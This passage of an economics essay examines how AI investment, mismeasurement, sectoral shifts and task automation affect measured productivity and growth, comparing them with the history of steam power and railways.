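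GDP subtracts imports from spending because they were produced in another country. A data centre that costs $100 million, including $60 million for foreign chips and servers, adds $100 million to investment and $60 million to imports, so GDP rises by $40 million. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), as reported by Axios, estimates that AI investment contributed about 0.73 points to US growth in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%. The contribution would have been larger if the equipment were American, since net imports of computers and parts alone took off 0.45 points.

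This kind of growth is a poor guide to productivity, because building a data centre uses hours as well as creating output. Output per hour hardly changes unless construction crews and electricians produce much more per hour than the average worker. Once the data centre is running, its chips count as capital and begin to affect productivity. Imported chips count in full. US workers can therefore gain from capital deepening, while the improvement in chipmaking appears in Taiwan's TFP.

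Two features of the national accounts can make the AI boom look better than it is. If the price index for investment captures improvements in chips but the index for imports misses them, real investment grows faster than real imports, and the difference is wrongly counted as American output. GDP also doesn't subtract depreciation. A company that buys $50 billion of chips lasting five years has to spend $10 billion a year to replace them as they wear out, and GDP counts that $10 billion like any other output. As spending moves from buildings to short-lived chips, GDP per hour rises faster than the income people can consume.

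### Investment that the accounts leave out

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) gives the best-known reason to expect official figures to understate a new technology's effect on productivity at first and overstate it later. To use a new technology, firms need new work processes, trained staff and reorganised departments. This intangible capital takes time to build, and accountants record most of its cost as an ordinary expense.

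Suppose an insurer's 100 employees produce services worth $10 million a year. The insurer assigns ten of them to spend a year redesigning how it handles claims, so that AI can do the routine part. Customers receive services worth only $9 million that year, and measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten are building something that will last. The next year, all 100 employees return to normal work and produce $11 million with the new process, so measured productivity rises by 22%. Because the accounts don't include the redesigned process as an input, the increase appears as TFP growth. On a chart, productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

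The size of the error follows from adding the missing investment to output and the missing capital to inputs:

$$g_A^{\text{true}} - g_A^{\text{measured}} = s_I\,(g_I - g_Y) - s_N\,(g_N - g_X)$$

The first term covers unmeasured investment, which is a share $s_I$ of output and grows at $g_I$ while measured output grows at $g_Y$. The second term covers the stock of unmeasured capital, which earns a share $s_N$ of income and grows at $g_N$ while measured inputs grow at $g_X$.

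Early in a boom, hidden investment might equal 2% of output and grow by 40% a year while measured output grows by 3%. That hides 0.74 points of growth. If the stock of hidden capital is still small, earning 2% of income and growing ten points faster than other inputs, it offsets 0.2 of those points. Official TFP growth is then about half a point too low. Years later, hidden investment grows only as fast as output, so it no longer hides any growth. If hidden capital now earns 5% of income and grows six points faster than other inputs, official TFP growth is 0.3 points too high.

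Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, once the intangible assets that accompany computer hardware and software are counted. The gap widened by about 0.3 points a year. They inferred the size of these assets from the stock market, which values companies with a lot of computer capital at more than they paid for it. If investors overvalue technology companies, the method overestimates their intangible assets.

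The theory is also hard to test during a boom, because an investment that will never pay off causes the same early dip as one that will. Evidence on individual companies helps. Jarmin's *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* cites a 2025 study by McElheran, Yang, Kroff and Brynjolfsson that found a J-curve among US manufacturers that adopted AI. Those manufacturers mostly used older forms of AI, and the curve may be shallower for a chatbot that staff can start using in an afternoon.

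Statisticians have narrowed this gap before. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis began counting software as investment in 1999 and later did the same for research and development. The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international standard, adds data to what counts as investment. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that statistical offices are to value data used in production at the total cost of producing it. Spending on retraining and reorganisation is still treated as an expense, not as investment.

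### AI that gets cheaper and better

Rapid improvements in a product are hard to capture in price indexes, and few products have improved as quickly as AI. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) tried to correct for this in *Measuring the AI Economy*. They used data centres' electricity use and the rental price of chips to estimate US spending on computing for AI at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.

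One estimate adjusts for quality by tracking the price of the cheapest AI model at each level of performance on standard tests. The price of a given amount of text at constant performance fell by about 97% a year. Answers also grew longer, by a factor of 2.2 a year, so the effective price fell by 94%. A dollar bought about 16 times as much AI as it had a year earlier. Spending also more than doubled each year, so the real output of AI models in use grew roughly 39-fold a year. Official price indexes for fast-moving technology seldom fall by more than 20% to 30% a year.

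Very little of this shows up in GDP, mostly because businesses buy much of the AI as an intermediate input, which GDP rightly subtracts. If statisticians overstate the price of that AI, they understate both the AI company's real output and its customers' real inputs, and the two errors cancel in the national total. But when AI is sold to households, exported or recorded as investment, overstating its price makes measured GDP growth too low.

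Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality gains passed into final output, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They offer these figures as an upper bound, and a rough check shows that it is a loose one. They put sales of AI services at $68 billion in 2024 and $164 billion in 2025. At 2025 prices, everything customers used in 2024 would have cost about $4 billion, a saving of $64 billion, or 0.2% of GDP. At 2024 prices, what they used in 2025 would have cost $2.6 trillion, more than 8% of GDP. Nobody would have paid that, since people found so many uses for AI because it had become cheap. The true benefit lies between the two, and an index that averages growth at old and new prices gives a figure near the middle, but when prices fall this steeply, the result depends more on the choice of index than on the data.

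Test performance is also a doubtful guide to value. A model that solves harder mathematics problems is no better at summarising an email, and Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that many people use powerful models for simple tasks.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, report higher prices for memory chips, which data centres need in large quantities, and for software, perhaps partly because it now includes AI features. If a program's price rises from $100 to $110 because it can do more, and the price index treats the extra $10 as inflation, measured real output is too low by that amount.

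### Free services, and services without a price

Many people use free chatbots, which have no sales, so the national accounts record almost nothing of their value to users. If someone drafts a simple contract with a chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $300, recorded consumption falls by $300. The person is better off, but measured total output falls. Output per hour may barely change, because the lawyer's hours disappear along with the fee.

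GDP measures production for the market and has never included the value people get beyond what they pay, whether for chatbots or for antibiotics. This omission makes it too low as a guide to living standards, but not obviously wrong as a guide to how efficiently businesses use labour and capital.

Some services have no market price, so the national accounts often measure their output by the cost of providing them. If output is defined as equal to inputs, a tax office that processes the same number of returns with 10% fewer staff shows a 10% fall in output and no change in productivity. This method understates GDP growth when AI makes public services more efficient. The headline BLS productivity figure avoids this bias by excluding government and nonprofits, but that also excludes their gains. Valuing data at cost, as the new international rules require, creates a similar problem, because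 a company that learns to collect the same data for half the money appears to have produced half as much.

Coyle and Poquiz argue that statistics should instead measure tasks and outcomes, such as patients treated successfully. That would solve the measurement problem in the tax office example, but outcomes can also improve for reasons other than treatment, such as patients quitting smoking.

### Was the last slowdown an illusion?

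Economists have already debated whether productivity statistics miss the benefits of the internet. Many people suspected they did when US productivity growth fell from about 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% over the following decade, just as smartphones and free online services arrived.

In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) found that the measurement errors were real but predated the slowdown. Official prices for computer equipment had also missed a lot of improvement before 2004, when more of the equipment was made in the United States. Correcting the figures raised growth more before 2004 than after, which made the slowdown in labour productivity slightly worse. A constant bias lowers measured growth by the same amount every year, so a bias can explain a slowdown only if it grows.

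Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, calculated how large the measurement error would have to be to explain the slowdown. Without the slowdown, US output in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher, far more than published estimates of what free online services were worth to consumers. Productivity growth also slowed in dozens of countries, and it slowed no more in those that used or made a lot of information technology than in the rest.

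The J-curve estimates also do not support the suspicion that mismeasurement explains the slowdown. They add 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth after 2004, a fifth of the 1.5-point slowdown, and most of the gap between measured and adjusted productivity had opened before the slowdown began.

Korinek and McKelvey accept this conclusion and do not think that mismeasured AI is moving the headline figures much today, but they worry about the future. Better chips and free search engines still needed a person to use them, which limited how much output could go unrecorded, whereas AI could replace that person. Once businesses compare AI's price with a wage rather than with the price of last year's model, that price might stop falling so fast, and AI's growth could appear in GDP rather suddenly.

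That is a reasonable case for preparing better statistics, but it weakens the claim that a large transformation could stay hidden. If AI did a tenth of the country's paid work, the effects on hours, wages and profits would be too large to miss, even if the price index were wrong. Mismeasurement can plausibly hide a few tenths of a point of annual growth for some years, perhaps half a point if unmeasured investment is booming, but it is a poor explanation for the absence of several points.

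### How a narrow gain and a broad gain would look

The national total doesn't show whether productivity gains come from the companies that make AI or the companies that use it, so industry-level figures are needed to tell them apart. Suppose AI producers have sales worth 3% of GDP and their TFP grows by 20% a year. By the Domar rule, which multiplies each industry's TFP growth by its sales as a share of GDP, they add 0.6 percentage points to national TFP growth. Industries with combined sales of 120% of GDP would add the same amount if each raised its TFP by an extra 0.5% a year.

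| | Gain confined to AI producers | Broad gain |
|---|---|---|
| TFP by industry | Very fast in chips, cloud computing and software, unchanged elsewhere | A little faster in most industries, including banking, shops and law firms |
| Prices | Computing gets much cheaper | Ordinary goods and services also get cheaper relative to wages |
| Hours per unit of output | Fall in a few industries | Fall in many |
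| If AI producers stop improving | The extra growth ends | Growth continues while other businesses are still adopting AI |

The industry accounts already contain hints of the right-hand column. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compares industries that use a lot of AI with the rest, before and after 2021. Annual TFP growth in the heavy users rose by about 2 percentage points relative to the others. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) finds that heavy use of AI was also associated with lower prices to purchasers.

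The first result is fragile. When Highfill and Samuels classified industries by their use of AI in 2018 instead of 2022, the difference shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. They had only two years of data after 2021. The heavy users also included the information sector, which produces AI, so some of the apparent gain among users could be a gain among producers. Identifying users is difficult too, since in the 2022 data 5% of companies reported using AI and 25% did not know whether they did.

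Errors in measured AI prices also make a narrow productivity gain look broader. Suppose an insurer spends 0.1% of its revenue on AI, and the amount of AI it gets for that money rises 16-fold in a year. If the price index misses the improvement, the insurer's measured inputs grow about 0.3 percentage points too slowly, and its measured TFP growth is about 0.3 points too high. The AI company's measured TFP growth is too low, so the producer's gain is recorded as its customers'.

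To tell them apart, statisticians would need separate figures for the production, use and price of AI. In June, Arora (2026), the director of BEA, promised to publish experimental estimates of the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year. These will cover production. In *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) expect to rely on private data for prices until government agencies collect their own, and they warn that changing the official surveys would take many years.

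## When does progress in one sector change the whole economy?

An industry's weight in national productivity growth changes as its products get cheaper and people spend a larger or smaller share of their money on them. Suppose AI services take 10% of all spending and productivity in supplying them grows by 20% a year, while the rest of the economy manages 1%. Leaving out sales between industries, national productivity grows by

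$$0.10 \times 20\% + 0.90 \times 1\% = 2.9\%$$

If AI's share of spending later falls to 2%, total productivity growth drops to about 1.4%, even though both sectors are improving as fast as before. If the share rises to 50%, total growth rises to 10.5%.

In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol argued that a fast-improving sector's share of spending tends to fall. His best-known example was the string quartet, which takes four players as long to perform as it did two centuries ago. The players' pay still has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, or they would take other jobs. Concerts, haircuts, lessons and nursing therefore become more expensive relative to goods that factories make faster every year. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. People buy more of the goods that get cheaper, but unless they buy much more, a growing share of their spending goes to the slow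 sectors, whose productivity growth then dominates the economy's average.

### Which way the share moves

How much more people buy depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of goods, written here as $\varepsilon$. In the simplest model of demand, the ratio of the two spending shares $s$ depends on the ratio of the two prices $p$ and a constant $c$ that reflects tastes:

$$\frac{s_{\text{fast}}}{s_{\text{slow}}} = c\left(\frac{p_{\text{fast}}}{p_{\text{slow}}}\right)^{1-\varepsilon}$$

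If prices follow costs, AI services in the example get about 16% cheaper each year relative to everything else. With an elasticity of 0.5, buyers use only 9% more of them relative to other goods, so relative spending on AI falls by 8%. With an elasticity of 1.5, they use 30% more, and relative spending rises by 9%.

| Elasticity | AI's share of spending after 20 years | National productivity growth by then |
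|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 2.9% |
| 1.5 | 38% | 8.3% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, AI changes the structure of the economy a good deal but hardly affects its growth rate by the end. People consume more than five times as much AI, relative to other things, as they did at the start. If workers earn similar pay everywhere, the AI sector's share of jobs falls from 10% to 2%, and the displaced workers move into nursing, teaching or building. Money and jobs shift to the sectors with slow productivity growth because productivity in AI grows so fast.

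Even in the optimistic case, the economy can never grow faster than the fast sector's 20%, however much people shift their spending towards AI. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, calls this case "Baumol's cost euphoria" and shows that consumer demand alone cannot make growth keep accelerating. That would require a change in how goods are made.

### Farms, factories and 89 kinds of spending

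Farming is the classic case of a sector whose share of workers shrank because it became more productive. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and less than 2% do now, though the country grows far more food. Manufacturing's share of workers fell from more than 25% in 1950 to less than 10% today. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites research by Julieta Caunedo and Elisa Keller, who found that better machinery was the main reason workers left farming and explains a third of the movement of workers into services.

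Workers also move between sectors for reasons other than relative prices. A family that becomes twice as rich doesn't eat twice as much, so farming's share would have fallen even if food had never become cheaper, and imports eliminated some factory jobs. But the economists Rachel Ngai and Christopher Pissarides showed in 2007 that different rates of productivity growth are enough to cause such shifts. In their model, when the elasticity of substitution between consumer goods is below 1, workers who make these goods move steadily into the sector with the slowest productivity growth, while the whole economy keeps growing at a stable rate. The share of workers making machines and materials for other firms stays constant, which matters for AI because firms buy much of it as an input.

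Nordhaus looked for the same pattern in US data. His 2008 study *Baumol's Diseases* found that industries with slow productivity growth tended to take a rising share of the money value of output, but the relationship was only marginally significant. He later found that, among 89 categories of consumption from 1929 to 2012, those whose prices fell fastest lost a little of their share of spending. This slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

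Information products were an exception. As a group, telephones, video services, internet access and similar categories fell in price and took a rising share of spending in every period Nordhaus examined. But the six categories showed no consistent pattern individually, so the exception is weak. AI looks similar so far. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that spending on it rose steeply while its effective price plunged. New products can gain share while people are still finding uses for them, so a few years of rising share are little evidence of where it will settle.

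### Weak links in production

Because firms use AI to make other things, its effect on growth also depends on how easily they can substitute it for other inputs. Nordhaus objected to the most optimistic forecasts because "the economy does not run on bits alone". According to Conversable Economist, Jones often points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is nowhere near that much more productive. Jones notes that a person still has to decide which equations are worth solving, even though computers can solve them instantly.

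Economists call such remaining steps bottlenecks or weak links. The standard illustration is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because of a rubber seal, the O-ring, although its other parts worked. Jones and Tonetti express the idea by treating output as a combination of many tasks:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $Y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ done, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the exponent inside the brackets is negative, so a task that becomes infinitely plentiful contributes zero to the sum. That task no longer limits output, but it cannot make up for a shortage of other tasks.

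This gives a simple formula for an extreme experiment. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that now account for a fraction $s$ of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Jones and Tonetti apply it to software, which makes up about 2% of GDP, and to all cognitive work, which they assume accounts for half of workers' earnings, or a third of GDP.

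| Elasticity between tasks | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

With their preferred value of 0.3, infinite cognitive work produces a gain of a little under a fifth, which is surprisingly small for a technology that would make half of all paid work free.

The result is also partly an artefact of holding everything else fixed, because the formula leaves the displaced office workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the same model would give a gain of nearly 50%. Adding machines and buildings would raise it further. Moving all those workers would require half the workforce to change occupation, so a modest gain in output could come with a huge change in jobs.

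The result also depends heavily on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti cite Alwyn Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for a related quantity, the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole. Nordhaus reviewed earlier studies and concluded that this elasticity was close to 1 and not reliably distinguishable from 1. All these estimates come from ordinary changes in prices and wages, so applying them to a world of free cognitive work is a large extrapolation.

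### How automation produced steady growth

Bottlenecks help to explain why two centuries of automation never caused a growth explosion. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published the best-known model in 2019, and Trammell and Korinek work through a version of it. In this model, machines can do some tasks and only people can do the rest. Each time the number of human tasks halves, twice as many workers are available for each remaining one, where they are most needed. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output per person grows at a constant rate, so the economy needs continual automation just to keep growing at its usual pace.

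Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much of past growth came from automating tasks. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. Their productivity at a given task rose at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. If American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

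The exact percentage deserves caution because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call heroic. It is easier to believe the qualitative point that a better threshing machine does little for an economy that still picks, packs and delivers everything by hand.

### When machines can build machines

Trammell and Korinek ask what would happen if machines could replace workers in every part of production. Output would then depend on capital alone, and capital's productivity would be the number of new machines a machine can build in a year. Suppose each $100 of machinery produces $40 of output a year, owners reinvest half of that output, and $5 of machinery wears out. The stock of machines then grows by 15% a year and doubles every five years, even without new inventions. If the machines also improve, the growth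 rate rises. Today this process stalls because there are too few people to work with the extra machines.

Land and raw materials could still run short. Trammell and Korinek respond that natural resources receive less than 5% of income, and that this share is not clearly rising. If capital's share rose from about a third to 95% and natural resources took the other 5%, each percentage point of technological progress would eventually support 20 points of output growth, compared with about 1.5 points now. Growth would then accelerate enormously, though less than if land were not scarce. This calculation assumes that the resource share stays at 5%. If firms could not economise on land or energy, the share would rise and growth would eventually reach a hard limit.

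Automating research alone is less certain to have such effects, because ideas get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 26%. If AI turned the extra output into 26% more research, technology would rise by another 8%, then by less than 3% in the next round, and the feedback would die away. Growth would still speed up for a while as more computing power went into research. If AI software became as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed by early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world.

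The feedback becomes explosive if each round is larger than the one before. Available estimates suggest this may hold for computer chips and AI software, where progress has been fast relative to growth in the number of researchers. These fields would also supply the automated researchers. But the estimates attribute all of a field's progress to its own research, although some may have come from ideas borrowed from other fields. Experiments that must run one after another could also slow research, as could a shortage of data that only real economic activity can provide.

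*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of feedback. Better technology makes research more productive, and a larger economy can pay for more research, so a loop that would fade on its own may keep going when the other reinforces it. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating other sectors by 5% produces a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. The result still holds when bottlenecks are added, as long as machines take over tasks fast enough.

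### The last tasks

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously people take bottlenecks. The models have a lot in common. In Trammell and Korinek's task model, too, a shortage of one task limits everything else, and in Jones and Tonetti's model, growth becomes explosive once machines can do everything. The models differ in whether and when machines perform the last essential tasks.

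Jones and Tonetti find that if machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks but are never able to do the other 5%, output rises about 3.6-fold at their preferred elasticity. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which they assume is 0.5% a year. If machines can eventually do the other 5% as well, growth has no limit. Nordhaus uses aircraft to illustrate the importance of the last tasks. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the pilot as a constraint.

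The last tasks to be automated might include calming a confused patient at night, rewiring an old house or running a kindergarten class. New tasks also keep appearing, so a list of today's jobs understates how much machines would have to learn. Trammell and Korinek reply that people have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, and a machine that matched all of them could do the new tasks too. They also argue that if a machine that can do any job exists at some high but fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. Full automation is therefore likely in the end, but we can't tell from this argument when it would happen.

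The speed of the change matters as much as the final outcome. Jones and Tonetti ran their model with machines improving at the rate seen across American business, and then with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry. In the slower version, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, whereas in the faster one incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks are never automated. The slower version's paths to explosive growth, to stagnation and to something in between look the same for about 75 years. If that is right, ordinary growth in the coming decades would not be evidence against an eventual explosion.

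Even the slower version is less tame than its early decades suggest. In its central case, the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in a number $\Phi$, with explosive growth above 1. It comes out at 0.95. With the population growing at rate $n$, income per person eventually grows at

$$g = \frac{\Phi\, n}{1-\Phi}$$

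With $n$ at 1%, that is about 19% a year, although the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate. Because 0.95 is so close to 1, a small error in the inputs could change the result to explosive growth.

### Wages and the labour share

Income in these models tends to flow to whatever is scarce, so the last tasks also determine how much workers receive. If people always do a few essential tasks, the automated tasks become so cheap that they generate almost no income, and Jones and Tonetti find that capital's share of income falls towards zero. If machines learn to do every task, capital's share rises to 100%. In their simulation, the first outcome occurs if people keep 3% of tasks and the second if they keep none.

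Pascual Restrepo studied the fully automated case in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it could do without. As computing power becomes abundant, machines take over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same job, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

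Workers' share of income can fall without their pay falling. Suppose all human workers together produce as much as 100 million machines. When there are 100 million machines, workers earn half of all income. If the number of machines grows to 9.9 billion, workers' share falls to 1% and the machines' owners get the other 99%, even if every worker is paid as much as before.

Wages could also rise quickly. If machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people, a vast supply of machines makes the work people still do more valuable. In a simulation by Nordhaus with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 between capital and labour, wages are growing by 200% a year after 80 years, although nearly all income goes to capital.

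Trammell and Korinek describe how wages could fall instead. Investors can put money into equipment that helps people work, such as vans and sewing machines, or into robots that work alone. As robots improve, investors move their money to them, leaving workers with less equipment. If a third of income in the part of the economy that employs people goes to the owners of equipment, and robots get 10% better each year, workers' technology has to improve by more than 5% a year for their wages to rise.

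Computing hardware and robots might themselves come to limit growth. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, assume that production requires both physical machines and the intelligence that directs them. As AI software becomes plentiful, hardware limits growth, and hardware's share of income rises towards 100%. If AI remains a tool that needs a human user, the share of income going to AI shrinks towards zero. The owners of AI software could therefore do badly in either case, provided competition keeps the software's price in line with its contribution. A shift of income to hardware would be a large rotation between investments, and it would make who owns the hardware matter far more to the rest of society than it does now. Growiec and colleagues cite a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.42 for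 US income before redistribution and more than 0.9 for ownership of public shares.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching acceleration

Nordhaus proposed looking for early signs of such a change in ordinary economic statistics. He defined the singularity as annual growth above 20% and listed six signs that should appear on the way there. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since updated some of these tests in *Tracking the economic singularity*, with the following results as of July 2026.

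| Expected sign | Nordhaus, 2017 draft | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous | Left out, because good estimates are hard to keep up to date |
| Productivity growth rises | No | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but about a century from the threshold | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Left out, because the ratio could move either way |
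| Computers, software and similar assets make up more of the capital stock | Yes, but more than a century from the threshold | Mild to strong evidence |
| Statistics miss large productivity gains | No | Left out for lack of regular data |

If the statistics understate improvements in computing, measured productivity should surge in industries outside technology that buy computing. Nordhaus checked these industries and found no broad surge.

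The published version, Nordhaus (2021), also tentatively concluded that the singularity is not near, but it used a somewhat different list of indicators. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, the list included the price of capital goods, which should plunge if a singularity were near, and wage growth, which should accelerate. Capital goods outside computing were getting cheaper only slowly, and wage growth was slowing.

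The century-long waiting times are the weakest part of Nordhaus's exercise because they come from extending past trends in a straight line, although the hypothesis he was testing is that change speeds up. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. The share was near 40% and had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, so at that rate it would reach 80% around 2100. Nordhaus also acknowledged that housing and measurement problems might explain part of the rise.

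The Stanford researchers track 12 indicators, including real interest rates and electricity generation. They rate two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Output, labour productivity and total factor productivity are all neutral. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both were rising long before generative AI arrived. They are weaker evidence than their rating suggests, because the researchers compare recent data with what would have been normal if each series had stopped trending in 2010, so the continuation of an older trend can count as evidence.

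Jones and Tonetti's model gives another reason not to rely too much on capital's share as an indicator of accelerating growth. In the central case of their slower version, growth accelerates for decades while capital's share stays close to 36%, because continuing automation raises the share and cheaper machines lower it by about as much.

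## What did steam power and railways change?

Steam power is the oldest technology that economists usually class as general-purpose. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but in 1830 Britain still got as much power from water wheels as from steam, about 165,000 horsepower each. Steam engines made up only about 1.5% of the country's capital.

Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting to measure how much steam added to British output per worker between 1760 and 1910. He treated stationary engines, railways and steamships as separate kinds of capital. For each, he summed the contributions from capital deepening, weighted by the share of national income earned by the equipment's owners, and from the industry's own TFP growth.

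Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the owners of stationary engines earned about 2.2% of national income, and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 percentage points a year. The rest came from cheaper power. After inflation, the cost of using one horsepower for a year fell from £7.90 in 1870 to £4.00 in 1910. On 9.7 million horsepower, that saved £38 million, or 1.8% of GDP, which adds another 0.05 points a year over four decades.

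| Percentage points a year | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | | | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | | | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The peak began about 80 years after Watt's patent, mainly because early engines burned too much coal. Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds to deliver one horsepower for an hour. High-pressure engines had cut that to 5 pounds by about 1850, and the best engines of the early twentieth century needed 2. Cornish tin mines, where coal was expensive, used high-pressure engines decades before anyone else, but these engines did not pay in cotton mills until engineers developed a better boiler in the early 1840s. The cost of a horsepower in a Manchester mill was therefore as high in 1830 as in 1800, then fell by 60%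 over the next 40 years. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

Crafts concludes that steam was never large enough to dominate British growth. His figures for the whole economy imply that output per worker grew by about 0.4% a year from 1780 to 1831 and by nearly 1.2% a year from 1831 to 1873. Steam accounts for a little over a third of that increase. Even at its peak, steam added less to growth than information technology did in the United States between 1974 and 1990.

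These totals leave out benefits that the owners of steam engines were not paid for. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg point out in *A General Purpose Technology at Work* that water power tied factories to places with suitable rivers. Steam, and especially the efficient Corliss engine that reached Britain in 1861, let manufacturers gather in cities, where they could share suppliers and skilled workers. Counting these benefits would mostly raise the figures for the later decades, so it would not shorten the delay.

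Workers also waited a long time for higher pay. Real wages stagnated in the early industrial revolution even as output per worker rose. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites research by Robert Allen that wages kept pace with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century. Many hand-loom weavers in Manchester worked 18-hour days for collapsing pay. But steam was probably not the main cause of the stagnation, because it added almost nothing to growth before 1830 and inventors had developed the major textile machines for other sources of power. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, also concludes that the period is not an example of a general-purpose technology doing major harm to living standards.

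### Fogel's social saving

Railways supplied most of steam's contribution in Britain between 1830 and 1870, and historians long considered them indispensable to American growth. In the 1960s the economic historian Robert Fogel tested that belief by estimating how much more it would have cost the United States to move its 1890 freight by water and wagon. He called the difference the social saving:

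$$S = (P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}})\,Q_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose railways carry 100 tons at $1 a ton and canals would charge $1.50. The social saving, which is the extra cost of sending the same freight by canal, is $50. This overstates the benefit to customers, who would have shipped less at $1.50. Leunig's formula for their true gain adds the full saving on freight they would have sent by canal to part of the saving on the rest. If they would have sent 60 tons by canal, they save $30 on those and gain perhaps another $10 on the other 40 tons, which were worth shipping at $1 but not at $1.50. Economists therefore often treated the social saving as an upper limit on the benefit.

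Fogel estimated that national output would have been 2.7% lower without the railways. The Minneapolis Fed's *railroad redux* gives his figure as 5% at most. If income per person grows at 2% a year, a 2.7% loss equals less than a year and a half of growth.

Fogel also argued that money spent on railways would otherwise have earned a normal return elsewhere, so the contribution of that capital should not be counted as a gain from the technology. Excluding it cuts steam's peak contribution in Britain by about half, from 0.41 to 0.21 percentage points a year.

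### Access to markets

The social saving measures cheaper transport and leaves out much of what people did with it. Comparing American counties that had railways with counties that did not would be misleading too, because a new line 200 miles away could bring a county customers or take them to a competitor. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, dealt with this by calculating each county's market access, which is approximately

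$$MA_c = \sum_d \tau_{cd}^{-\theta}\,N_d$$

where $N_d$ is the population of county $d$, $\tau_{cd}$ is the cost of shipping goods there from county $c$, and $\theta$ measures how quickly trade falls off as that cost rises. A county has good access if it can reach many people cheaply, whether or not it has a railway of its own.

Donaldson and Hornbeck mapped the railways and waterways, found the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties, and compared changes in access to markets with changes in the value of farmland from 1870 to 1890. Land values rose by about 1.1% for each 1% improvement in access. Removing every railway in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 64%. They found that feasible new canals, the alternative Fogel had suggested, would have offset only 13% of that loss, and better country roads 20%.

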